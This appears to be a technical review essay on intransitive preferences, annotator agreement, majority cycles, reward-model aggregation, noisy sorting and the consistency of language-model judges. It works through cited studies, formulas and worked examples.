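*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to distinguish intransitive preferences from mistakes. People usually answer easy questions faster and more accurately than hard ones, so mistakes tend to be slow. If noise caused most cycles, we would expect at least one slow choice in each.

Under this method, someone counts as preferring A to B only if, for every possible time limit, they chose A more often than B in the answers they gave within that limit. Suppose Maria picks A in 12 of 20 answers. If A is ahead among her answers that took less than one second, less than two seconds, and so on for every limit, she counts as preferring A. If B is ahead among her fastest answers, the result is inconclusive, even though she picked A more often overall.

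The reasoning assumes that each answer comes from a momentary feeling that favours A or B with some strength, and that stronger feelings produce faster answers. If A leads at every deadline, feelings above any given strength favour A at least as often as B. Her average feeling must therefore favour A. This holds for noise of any shape, provided it averages to zero.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the other, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. In the scanner study, for example, Participant 26 had a majority cycle with rates of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the response times did not confirm the last preference, so the researchers called the result inconclusive. Participant 27 had a cycle with rates of 65%, 90% and 60%, and the response times confirmed all three preferences.

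The researchers call any loop of options a "revealed cycle" if the method can determine every preference in it, even if the person's choices didn't form a cycle or the preferences turn out to be transitive. The method could do so for 21% of loops in the first experiment and 54% in the second. On average, 19% of each participant's revealed cycles in the first experiment and 14% in the second were intransitive. In an earlier version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2023) also reported that the method confirmed 19% and 40% of the majority cycles as intransitive. The others could have come from either noise or intransitive preferences.

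Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the confirmed cycles. This conclusion is too strong for data of this size. Their proof treats the choice rates and response-time distributions as known, but the experiments only estimate them from a limited number of answers. For example, Participant 27's last preference rests on 12 of 20 answers, and a fair coin would give at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time.

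The method also assumes that response times reflect strength of preference in the same way throughout. If the professor with three meeting places answered equally fast every day, each of her two-thirds majorities would lead at every deadline, and the method would wrongly classify her as intransitive.

Birnbaum's repeated questions and the response times rest on different assumptions, and both suggest that some people have intransitive preferences over some gambles. How often this happens with chatbot responses is unknown. The experiments used options with two or three visible attributes, designed so that a gain on one attribute meant a loss on another, which makes cycles more likely than among ordinary responses.

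### People with several priorities

Some people may have no settled preference for an experiment to find. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person with several priorities, each giving a consistent ranking of the options, and no rule that always settles conflicts between them. They call this internal pluralism. In their main example, an automated system must steer a runaway trolley towards one of two groups. Someone may want the system to save as many people as possible and also to protect their own family. If the choice is between a thousand strangers and their mother, they may be unable to give an answer they would stand by.

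Flanigan and Si distinguish this conflict from indifference, such as not caring whether the trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag. In either case, someone forced to choose may answer arbitrarily. If they guess on all three pairs in a triple, their answers will form a cycle a quarter of the time, even though they hold no intransitive preference.

Some priorities also concern the whole pattern of decisions. A person who wants the harm to fall fairly across social groups cannot say whom to spare in one case without knowing what happens in the others. If they imagine different background cases each time, their answers will look inconsistent. Flanigan and Si show that researchers cannot detect some of these priorities from comparisons of single cases, however many they collect.

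Letting people answer "undecided" avoids some arbitrary answers and can make each question more informative. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many strangers' lives would matter as much to Tomás as one relative's life. If he has to choose between the relative and 100 strangers, his answer shows only whether that number is above or below 100. If he answers "undecided", the number is probably close to 100, which rules out far more possibilities.

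In Flanigan and Si's simulations, a learning program needed considerably fewer questions when the simulated people could report indecision, even if they did not say whether they were torn or indifferent. The simulated people followed the researchers' own model, but real annotators might also press "undecided" to avoid a tiring question, which would make the reduction in questions smaller.

### Language models' own choices

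*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests the idea of a mixture of orders on language models. Its main results are about models' choices, not people's. Seven models compared every pair of items within each of four 50-item lists, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. They answered each question with different wordings and with the two items in both positions.

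In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices broke strong stochastic transitivity by more than any single set of scores with independent noise could explain. Choices can break this condition without forming a cycle, but some of the models' choices did form cycles. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

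Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry orders and tested it on pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases it predicted the choices at least as well as a single order. The improvement was largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and the cities.

Different orders do not always mean different values. The model DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its orders and 41st in its main one, which looks like a recurring error about one city. The researchers acknowledge that errors affecting several comparisons together could produce similar results, and that they have no independent check on the orders they inferred.

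They also fitted the mixture to people's answers to the car dilemmas and found three orders. The largest (59% weight) tended to favor protecting children and pregnant women, while another (26%) tended to favor protecting doctors and executives. These answers came from many people, so the orders may reflect different groups of people rather than individuals who switch between orders.

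## When annotators disagree with one another

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two annotators gave the same answer. It can make annotators look more reliable than they are, because people who guess also agree sometimes. If Maria and Tomás each toss a coin to choose between two responses, they will match about half the time.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually correct for guessing by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce, then dividing by the largest possible improvement on chance:

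corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose pairs of annotators agree 67% of the time and each of two options receives half of all answers. Two random answers would match with probability 0.5² + 0.5², or 50%. Corrected for chance, agreement is (0.67 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.34, which is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With three annotators per question, agreement would be 67% if they were unanimous on half the questions and split two to one on the rest, whereas random answers would be unanimous on a quarter of the questions.

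Fleiss' kappa applies this formula to groups of annotators and estimates chance agreement from how often each answer occurs overall. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The two measures are nearly the same when there are two options, but alpha can also handle missing answers and different kinds of scale, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains. Both are 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

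The correction for chance is larger when one answer dominates. If 90% of answers are "yes", two annotators would agree by chance 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the time, so annotators who agree 82% of the time score zero. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which classified how research papers report their annotation, found that several categories had low alphas despite high raw agreement for this reason. Preference studies that shuffle which response appears on the left mostly avoid the problem, because each side then wins about half the time.

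### How much annotators agree

Agreement between annotators ranges from slight to moderate in recent preference studies. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) asked people to grade search results and worked out from the grades which of two ranking programs each person preferred. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), annotators compared replies from AI caregivers in conversations about dementia care. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) collected votes on AI-generated videos. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had professional designers rank AI-generated graphic designs. It also cites DesignPref, a 2025 dataset of designers' choices between user interfaces.

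| Study | Material | Annotators | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 400 pairs of care replies | 3 per pair | kappa 0.52, alpha 0.59 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 311 contests between search rankings | 46, with 3 per contest | 72% raw, kappa 0.42 |
| Inbasekar and colleagues | 750 pairs of videos | 7 | 67% raw, alpha 0.27 |
| DesignPref | About 12,000 comparisons of interfaces | 20 designers | alpha 0.25 |
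| Zhu and colleagues | Overall rankings of four designs for each of 160 prompts | Two groups of 5 designers | alpha about 0.19 |

The two text studies have the highest agreement figures, but that doesn't show that people agree more about text. Each preference in the search study combines grades for up to ten documents, so a mistake in grading one document may not change the preference. The care study's alpha also gives partial credit for near misses, which isn't possible with a two-way choice.

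The video study is a rare case where disagreement between annotators can be compared with one annotator's inconsistency. One annotator, a co-author, judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time, whereas two different annotators agreed only 66.9% of the time. If everyone were as consistent as the co-author and all pairs were equally hard, two annotators would have to prefer different videos in about 29% of comparisons to produce the 66.9% figure. If the other annotators were less consistent, inconsistency would explain more of the disagreement.

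Even so, the pooled votes separated the six video models into three tiers. The top model scored 1614 points and the bottom one 1355, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Disagreements about single videos partly cancelled out over 50 prompts. But three of the seven annotators cast 83% of the votes, and Inbasekar and colleagues calculated the margins of error by resampling votes rather than annotators, so the margins don't show how much a different set of annotators might change the order.

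### When majorities go in circles

Majority votes can form a Condorcet cycle even when each person's choices are perfectly consistent. Zhu and colleagues report no cycles in individual designers' choices, but the majority votes of five designers formed a cycle on about 12% of prompts.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, studied how likely such cycles are. They first proved that, if no vote is tied, some set of scores can agree with every majority exactly when there is no cycle. Checking for cycles of three is enough, because every longer cycle contains one. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then either A beats C, and A, C and D form a cycle, or C beats A, and A, B and C form one.

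Three responses can be ranked in six orders. When Liu and colleagues generated random mixes of these orders, about 6% had a majority cycle. If three people each choose an order at random, the chance of a cycle is similar, at 1 in 18.

Adding responses raises the chance quickly. For three people with random orders, the proof divides n responses into separate groups of three. Each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, independently of the others, so

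P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − (17/18)^(n/3)

with n/3 rounded down. This gives at least 44% for 30 responses and 85% for 100. The true chances are higher, because the formula ignores every triple that spans two groups. Ten responses already contain 120 triples, and on average 6.7 of them would be cycles.

The general result is that the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as responses are added. It holds for at least three people who each independently draw a strict order. The orders can be completely random or follow the Plackett–Luce model, in which each response has a weight that governs how often people pick it. Under that model, the weights must stay within fixed limits, and the number of people must stay the same as responses are added.

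Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but their assumptions support a narrower claim. In the Plackett–Luce case, a response with a larger weight beats one with a smaller weight more than half the time, so majorities across the whole population would follow the weights. The cycles appear because a few people judge many responses of similar quality, and asking enough additional people about the same responses would remove them. Some real populations may have lasting cycles, but this theorem doesn't show that they do. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few responses at a time.

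A cycle matters less if one response, called a Condorcet winner, beats all the others. In one of the paper's examples, A beats B with 51% of the vote, B beats C with 51%, and C beats A with 54%. A fourth response, D, beats A, B and C with 53%, 52% and 51%. No ranking of all four agrees with every majority, but D is still the clear choice for first place.

If no response beats all the others, there must be a cycle. Every response loses to at least one other, so moving repeatedly from a response to one that beats it eventually leads back to a response already visited.

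Under the same assumptions, the chance of having a Condorcet winner also falls towards zero, but much more slowly. With three people, it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses about halves the chance. As responses are added, a cycle therefore tends to appear well before the Condorcet winner disappears. This is a bigger problem for someone who needs a complete ranking than for someone who only wants the best response.

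### Testing for factions

Zhu and colleagues used cycles to investigate why their designers disagreed. The designers might have answered at random, shared a rough order with individual variation, or belonged to groups with opposed tastes. For each prompt, five designers compared the outputs of four image generators in pairs, and the researchers turned each designer's choices into a ranking. They did this for nine criteria, such as colour harmony and typography, with 80 prompts per criterion.

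They compared three statistics with what random rankings would produce. One was the average Kendall's tau between designers, which would be zero for random rankings. It ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether the image correctly showed the text requested in the prompt.

Another measure of agreement was the size of the majority on each pair of images, which averaged 72% to 77% of the designers, depending on the criterion. Random rankings would give about 69%, according to the probabilities in the paper's appendix, although its main table lists 62.5%. These majorities were therefore only slightly larger than chance would produce. The designers were unanimous on 17% of pairs, compared with 6% for random rankings, and split three to two on 47%, compared with 62.5%.

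The third statistic was the share of prompts on which the majorities formed a cycle. Cycles will be rarer than under random rankings if designers share an order and only sometimes depart from it, because most majorities will then follow that order. Cycles will be more common if three factions of similar size hold the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B.

For comparison, the researchers drew samples of four items and five people from three older datasets:

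| Rankings | Average tau | Share with a majority cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-generated pictures (HPSv2) | 0.30 | 6.0% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.22 | 14.6% |
| Types of sushi | 0.14 | 10.7% |
| Graphic designs, by criterion | 0.10 to 0.22 | 6.2% to 15.0% |
| Random | 0 | 21.1% |

All nine criteria had fewer cycles than random rankings would produce, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Across all nine, 84 of the 720 prompts had a cycle, compared with about 152 expected by chance. This is good evidence that the designers weren't ranking at random.

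Two factions can produce no cycles at all, so the low cycle rates don't justify Zhu and colleagues' further conclusion that there are no factions. Suppose three designers rank four images A-B-C-D and two rank them C-D-A-B. The majority always follows the order of the group of three, so there are no cycles. The average tau between designers is 0.2 and the average majority is 73%, both within the range of the real data. A low cycle rate makes three or more evenly matched factions with rotating orders unlikely, but it cannot distinguish a shared order from a split between two factions.

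It would help to check whether the same people agree with each other across prompts. In the group that judged aesthetics, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer on all five criteria. In the other group, one designer was in that pair on three of four criteria. The researchers suggest giving such designers less weight or collecting a second round of answers. A second round would be more informative because it could distinguish unusual but consistent tastes from carelessness.

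### What to do with a split vote

An example from Liu and colleagues shows how much the treatment of disagreement can matter. Two annotators rank three responses A-B-C, and three others rank them C-A-B. C beats both A and B by three to two, and all five annotators prefer A to B.

One option is to keep only the majority's choice for each pair. C then wins both its comparisons and comes first. This works well if the minority votes are mistakes, but it gives a three-to-two split the same weight as a unanimous vote. Nearly half of the designers' comparisons were three-to-two splits.

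Keeping every vote preserves those margins. A model trained on all the votes is trained to predict a 60% chance that C beats A, rather than a certainty. But no set of Bradley–Terry scores can match all three results here. C beats A and B equally often, which implies that A and B have the same score, yet A always beats B. When every pair has the same number of votes, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. A averages 70%, C 60% and B 20%, so A comes first even though most annotators prefer C.

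Analysts can also weight annotators by estimated reliability. A common extension of Bradley–Terry gives each annotator a reliability r between 0 and 1:

P(annotator picks A) = r × P(A beats B) + (1 − r) × P(B beats A)

Someone with r = 1 follows the shared scores, while someone with r = 0.5 is guessing and has no effect on the ranking. The method estimates r mainly from how well each person's answers fit everyone else's. If most annotators like short answers and Tomás consistently prefers detailed ones, his r can fall below 0.5, and his votes for detail then count as evidence for brevity. In the five-person example, giving the larger group more than two-thirds of the total weight would be enough to put C first. Estimating reliability from each person's answers to repeated questions would avoid penalising people for being in a minority, but it would still rate consistently biased people as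 reliable.

Zhu and colleagues recommend a single model that gives more weight to comparisons on which designers agreed, and advise against a mixture of models for different tastes. This advice is weaker than it looks because it depends on their conclusion that the designers don't divide into factions.

If there are factions, a developer can fit a separate model to each, given enough answers to identify the groups and estimate their scores. Someone still has to decide which model to use for whom, or how to combine them. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining them in proportion to group size. In the example, a chatbot would give response A 40% of the time and C 60%. This preserves minority tastes, which seems reasonable for a poem but not for a factual question on which the minority is wrong. The researchers suggest approximating these proportions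 by the share of annotators who put each response first, which would ignore everyone's second choice.

Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on win rates between pairs instead of scores, may not preserve minority tastes either. Liu and colleagues show that, when fully optimised, it mixes several responses only if there is no Condorcet winner. Here it would always give C.

### Finding a winner from one label per pair

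Developers often collect only one label for each pair, because a second would double the cost. Xiao and colleagues prove that one label per pair can be enough for a reward model to give a Condorcet winner the highest score. The proof requires that every pair of responses to the prompt has exactly one label and that the model can give each response whatever score best fits the labels. The result holds even if different annotators label different pairs and the labels contain cycles.

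This is because the fitted scores then rank responses by their number of wins. If one of ten responses beats all the others, it has nine wins and no other response can have more than eight. If the labels form a complete order without cycles, the scores reproduce that order too.

However, the theorem concerns the winner in the recorded labels, which may not be the response that most people prefer. Suppose a new member of the five-person group is chosen at random to label each pair. C, the group's true Condorcet winner, wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24%. If one annotator ranks all the responses instead, as in the procedure OpenAI described in 2022, the recorded winner is that person's favourite.

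When several annotators label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority label instead of on each vote separately. The scores then follow the number of majority wins, known in voting theory as the Copeland rule. If all five people in the example label every pair, C always comes first. But the majority label omits the size of the majority, so the reward model would treat C's narrow wins and A's unanimous win over B as equally decisive.

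## How errors build up as alternatives are added

Ranking 100 chatbot responses instead of 10 increases the number of pairs to compare from 45 to 4,950, and the number of triples that could form a cycle from 120 to 161,700. In general, n alternatives make n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. The number of contradictions therefore grows quickly even if the annotators are as careful as before. The ranking doesn't have to get worse, though, because each alternative also takes part in more comparisons.

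### Counting circular triads

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring an annotator's consistency by counting the circular triads in a full set of pairwise comparisons. Their formula needs only the number of wins for each alternative. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one alternative beats the other two. An alternative with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of alternatives it beat. Subtracting these from all the triples leaves the circular ones:

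circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all alternatives

The largest possible number is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. The coefficient of consistency compares the two:

coefficient = 1 − (circular triads / largest possible number)

A coefficient of 1 means that there are no cycles, and 0 means that there are as many as possible.

Suppose Maria judges all ten pairs of five responses. Nine of her answers follow the order A-B-C-D-E, but she prefers E to A. A and B then have three wins each, C has two, and D and E have one each. Counting the pairs of wins for each response gives 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7. Five responses form ten triads, so 10 − 7 = 3 are circular (A-B-E, A-C-E and A-D-E). The maximum for five responses is five circular triads, so her coefficient of consistency is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4.

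If her one exception had been B over A instead, her answers would fit the order B-A-C-D-E perfectly, so there would be no cycle and her coefficient would be 1. Reversing a single answer in an otherwise perfect set creates one circular triad for every alternative ranked between the two being compared. The coefficient therefore drops sharply after an isolated mistake about a distant pair but does not change after one about neighbours.

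The coefficient also depends on the number of alternatives. Random answers make a quarter of triples circular on average, so someone who tosses a coin for every comparison among 10 alternatives can expect 30 of the 120 triples to be circular. At most 40 can be, which gives a coefficient of 0.25. With 100 alternatives, the coefficient is about 0.03. The share of triples that are circular is a safer basis for comparing sets of different sizes.

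### A constant error rate

The simplest model of mistakes assumes that the alternatives have a true order and that each answer contradicts it with probability e, independently of the other answers. Take three alternatives whose true order is A-B-C. Their comparisons can form a cycle in two ways:

- Only the answer about A and C is wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)².
- The answers about A and B and about B and C are both wrong, but the one about A and C is right, which has probability e²(1 − e).

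Adding these gives

P(circular) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

The two terms add up to e(1 − e) because both contain that factor, and their remaining factors, (1 − e) and e, add up to 1. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya get the same result for this model. When e is 0.1, the terms are 0.081 and 0.009, so 9% of triples are circular.

| With e = 0.1 | 10 alternatives | 100 alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
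| Expected circular triads | 10.8 | 14,553 |
| Share of all triples | 9% | 9% |
| Largest possible number | 40 | 41,650 |
| Coefficient of consistency | 0.73 | 0.65 |

An annotator with a 10% error rate is just as reliable in the larger set but produces over a thousand times as many contradictions. The coefficient falls only because the largest possible share of circular triples shrinks from a third to about a quarter. The expected share of circular triples is 9% however many alternatives there are, so the expected coefficient stays above 1 − 4 × 0.09, or 0.64.

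A coefficient from a small set is also a rough estimate. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya prove that, in this model, the number of circular triads grows in proportion to n³, while its typical variation grows only as n². At a 10% error rate, the coefficient's standard deviation is about 0.15 with 10 alternatives and 0.016 with 100. The same annotator could easily score 0.6 on one set of 10 and 0.85 on another.

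### What averages out

Suppose the researcher compares every pair once and ranks the alternatives by their number of wins. With 10 alternatives and e = 0.1, the best one wins an average of 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 comparisons. The second-best wins an average of 7.3, because it should beat eight alternatives and lose to one. The average gap between neighbours in the true ranking is always 1 − 2e wins, here 0.8, however many alternatives there are.

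Chance moves each total up or down by a typical amount of

standard deviation = √((n − 1) × e × (1 − e))

The random variation is 0.9 wins with 10 alternatives and 3.0 with 100. The distance between the best and the worst alternative grows faster, from 7.2 expected wins to 79.2, so the random variation shrinks from about 12% of that distance to about 4%. This makes it easier to tell roughly where an alternative belongs.

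The order of neighbours becomes less certain as alternatives are added. Win counts put two neighbours in the right order about 73% of the time with 10 alternatives, if a coin toss settles ties, but only about 58% with 100. Asking about the two directly gives the right answer 90% of the time, but in a set of 100 that answer is only one of the 99 results in each alternative's total, and the other 98 add mostly noise. Win counts are much more reliable for alternatives ten places apart, which they order correctly about 97% of the time.

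The ranking as a whole improves because most pairs in a large set are far apart. Its expected Kendall's tau with the true order rises from about 0.84 to 0.93, even as the coefficient of consistency falls from 0.73 to 0.65.

### When mistakes fall mostly on close pairs

A constant error rate is unrealistic for most material, because people rarely confuse an excellent response with a terrible one. In the Bradley–Terry model, errors become less likely as the gap between two scores grows. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with equal score gaps between neighbouring items in the ranking.

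Suppose annotators choose wrongly 25% of the time between neighbouring alternatives. The model then implies error rates of 10% for alternatives two places apart, 3.6% for three places and 1.2% for four. With 10 alternatives, we would expect about 2.1 circular triads and a coefficient of 0.95. With 100, we would expect about 30 circular triads and a coefficient of 0.999. A constant error rate of 10% would instead produce an expected 14,553 circular triads among 100 alternatives.

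The difference arises because each new alternative has only a few close rivals. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, under this model, the number of circular triads grows in proportion to the number of alternatives, n, while the total number of triads grows in proportion to n³. The share of triads that are circular therefore shrinks towards zero.

This depends on new alternatives extending the range of quality. If 90 new responses all fall between the existing best and worst, they reduce the gaps and create many more close pairs. In Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's general model, each alternative's quality is drawn at random from the same distribution, so the expected share of circular triples is the same however many alternatives there are. The top of Arena's table is crowded in this way, with 18 points separating the first model from the twelfth in September 2026.

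### Sorting when a second answer adds nothing

If repeated questions give independent answers, a researcher can recover the exact order by asking each question enough times. At an error rate of 10%, a majority of nine answers is wrong less than once in a thousand questions. In *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) studied the harder case in which a researcher gets only one answer per pair. This happens when two football teams play each other once a season, or when a single expert judges each pair. Asking again doesn't help either if an annotator makes the same mistake every time because she always skips the last line of a response.

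No method can then reliably recover the exact order, because only one uncertain answer separates each pair of neighbours. Braverman and Mossel instead look for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. They prove that, for large sets, this order is very likely to be close to the true one. On average, alternatives are within a fixed number of places of their true positions, however large the set. The largest error grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n, so each doubling of the set adds only a fixed number of places.

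Win counts do worse under a constant error rate. Their typical error grows with the square root of the number of alternatives, from about 1 place among 10 to 4 among 100 and 12 among 1,000.

The proof compares the true order with other possible orders. If a wrong order differs from the true one on m pairs, it can fit the answers at least as well only if at least half of the answers about those pairs are wrong. At a 10% error rate, the chance of this is at most e^(−0.32m), where e is about 2.718. This upper bound is about 4% for 10 pairs and about one in nine million for 50. Many more orders differ from the true one on many pairs than on a few, but beyond a certain number of pairs, the chance that each order fits this well shrinks faster than the number of such orders grows.

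These results describe how errors grow in very large sets and don't predict the error in an ordinary one. At a 10% error rate, the constant in the proof allows an average displacement of about 50 places, so the guarantee is useless for ranking 100 responses. The original algorithm was also far too slow to use. In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) give a fast algorithm for constant error rates below 25% and prove that no method can improve on either growth rate. More computing power would not remove the remaining errors, because the answers don't contain enough information to correct them.

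Braverman and Mossel (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, prove a similar closeness result for complete ranked lists. They use the Mallows model, in which each pair a list puts in the wrong order makes that list less likely by the same factor.

These guarantees may not hold if annotators share a bias. The 2007 proof allows some dependence between answers, but each answer must have a better than even chance of being right, whatever the other answers were. If annotators have chosen one long, inaccurate response over ten better ones, they will probably choose it over the eleventh too, and it could end up dozens of places too high in a large set.

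### How sorting can hide contradictions

Comparing all 4,950 pairs of 100 responses takes a lot of work, so a researcher might use a sorting procedure that skips most of them. *Just Sort It!* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) analyses Quicksort, a standard method in computing. Quicksort picks one response at random as a pivot and compares all the others with it. It then splits the others into a better group and a worse group, and sorts each group in the same way. If the answers are consistent, sorting 100 responses takes about 650 comparisons on average.

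Quicksort infers the other pairs by assuming that preferences are transitive. If A beat the pivot and C lost to it, the procedure ranks A above C without a direct comparison. It therefore never includes a comparison that could complete a cycle.

Suppose Maria prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the first pivot is B, Quicksort returns A-B-C. If it is A, the result is C-A-B, and if it is C, the result is B-C-A. Each time, the two recorded answers fit the list. Even if someone tossed a coin for every answer in a long sort, the recorded answers would all fit the final list, so a lack of circular triads in sorted data is not evidence that the annotator was consistent.

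A wrong answer can also affect pairs that nobody compared. Suppose the first pivot ranks 50th of 100, and the annotator mistakenly prefers the 90th-ranked response to it. That response then goes into the better group and stays there, even if it loses every later comparison. Maystre and Grossglauser prove that the total displacement across all responses is at most twice the sum of the rank gaps between the wrongly ordered pairs. Here the gap is 40, so the mistake can add up to 80 places to the total.

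Such mistakes are rare under Bradley–Terry if the scores are well spread out. Maystre and Grossglauser show that if the average gap between neighbouring scores stays the same as the number of alternatives, n, grows, Quicksort's total displacement grows in proportion to n and its largest error grows at most in proportion to log n. Noisy sorting with every pair compared has the same growth rates.

But a single run doesn't average out any errors. A 2008 theorem by the computer scientist Nir Ailon, cited by Maystre and Grossglauser, shows that under Bradley–Terry, one run of Quicksort puts any two alternatives in the right order exactly as often as a direct question would, even if the run never compared them. If annotators choose correctly between two neighbours 75% of the time, a single sort puts those neighbours in the right order 75% of the time.

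Running the sort several times, with new pivots and answers each time, reduces the errors. Maystre and Grossglauser combine the resulting lists with the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins. They prove that, with enough runs, this recovers the exact position of all but a shrinking fraction of alternatives. Comparing the lists also reveals contradictions that a single list would not show.

### Consistency and stability in model judges

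A judge can be perfectly consistent within each run and still produce a different ranking every time. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks an order at random at the start of each run and bases all its answers on it. Its coefficient is always 1, but its rankings are unrelated from one run to the next. Another judge might give the same answers on every run, including the same cycles, and so always produce the same ranking despite a low coefficient.

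The researchers tested three small language models as judges: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In three datasets of people seeking homeless services in St. Louis, the judges had to choose the more vulnerable of two households. In a fourth, they had to choose which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. The datasets ranged from 325 single adults to 698 families.

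Each judge compared a random 40% of the pairs, and the researchers estimated the coefficient from triples in which it had compared all three pairs. They then repeated the process with a new random 40% and calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. The results for three of the datasets were as follows:

| Dataset | Measure | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 561 young people | Coefficient | 0.917 | 0.851 | 0.839 |
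| | Tau between runs | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.925 |
| 698 families | Coefficient | 0.867 | 0.815 | 0.793 |
| | Tau between runs | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| 500 emergency patients | Coefficient | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.819 |
| | Tau between runs | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

Llama had the highest coefficient in all four datasets, and Qwen had the highest tau. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that consistency and stability are separate properties and that practitioners should measure both. The data on families support this best, since Qwen's answers there contained the most cycles but its rankings were clearly the most stable. For the emergency patients, the three tau values are so close that a third run could easily change their order.

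The tau values also mix two sources of instability. A model might answer the same question differently on the second run, but most of the questions also change, since only about 40% of the second run's pairs appeared in the first. Pokharel and colleagues demonstrate the effect of changing the questions with simulated answers to every pair of 30 alternatives. Rankings from two samples, each containing 20% of this same set of answers, had a tau of about 0.55, compared with 1 when both used all the answers. The estimated coefficient averaged about 0.86 throughout.

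Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of circular triples stayed roughly constant as the number of people being ranked grew. They take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry prediction that the models' mistakes become rarer as the gap between two people widens. But they drew the smaller sets at random from the full ones, so every triple was equally likely to remain, and the expected share would have been the same under any pattern of mistakes. To test their explanation, they could have checked whether the circular triples occurred mainly among people with similar ranks.

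They recommend comparing every pair of about 30 cases before ranking a large set, which is sensible because the trial takes only 435 comparisons. If the coefficient is high but the rankings are unstable, they advise collecting more comparisons. They also say that extra data cannot fix a low coefficient. This is true if the same errors recur each time the questions are repeated, but not if the errors are independent. With independent errors on 10% of answers, 100 alternatives have a coefficient of only 0.65, yet ranking them by win counts already gives a tau of 0.93 with the true order. Repeating the questions would raise tau further.

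Neither measure can detect a stable bias, as the researchers acknowledge. A judge that ranked households alphabetically would score 1 on both.

### What carries over to people

The formulas apply to any judge, but people's error rates vary with the question, the person and the time. Kingsley (2006), in *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments*, analysed the choices of 327 students who each compared 155 pairs. The pairs came from ten goods, such as a restaurant meal and a wildlife refuge, and 11 sums of money. Kingsley ranked each student's options by their number of wins and found that 3,688 of the 50,685 choices (7.3%) went against the ranking.

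At the end of the session, without telling the students, the experimenters repeated all the flagged choices and ten of each student's other choices. The students reversed 61% of the flagged choices but only 9% of the others. Most of the contradictions therefore did not recur, which suggests that asking again would often help. Peterson and Brown (1998), who collected the data, also concluded in *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison* that the data supported transitivity.

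Repeating only the flagged choices would miss many unstable answers. If the repeated unflagged choices were typical, students would have reversed about 4,200 unflagged choices in all, compared with 2,256 flagged ones. Unstable answers can go unflagged because a wrong or arbitrary choice between neighbours often fits the ranking it helped to create.

Kingsley found fewer flagged choices between options whose win counts were further apart, as we would expect if people make most of their mistakes on close pairs. However, the method itself produces part of this pattern, because each mistaken choice takes a win from the better option and gives one to the worse, which narrows the measured gap between them.

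Flagged choices also became rarer as the session went on. Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods*, attribute such improvement to preferences that start out imprecise and become clearer as people make choices. The experimenters here randomised the order of the questions so that the early mistakes would not always fall on the same pairs.

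People also differ in how many cycles they produce, but these differences are only moderately stable. In *Paired comparisons intransitivity*, Hendel gave school students the same questionnaire twice, two years apart. Their intransitivity scores correlated at 0.34 in the younger group and 0.44 in the older one. An annotator's inconsistency on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence that they will be unreliable years later.

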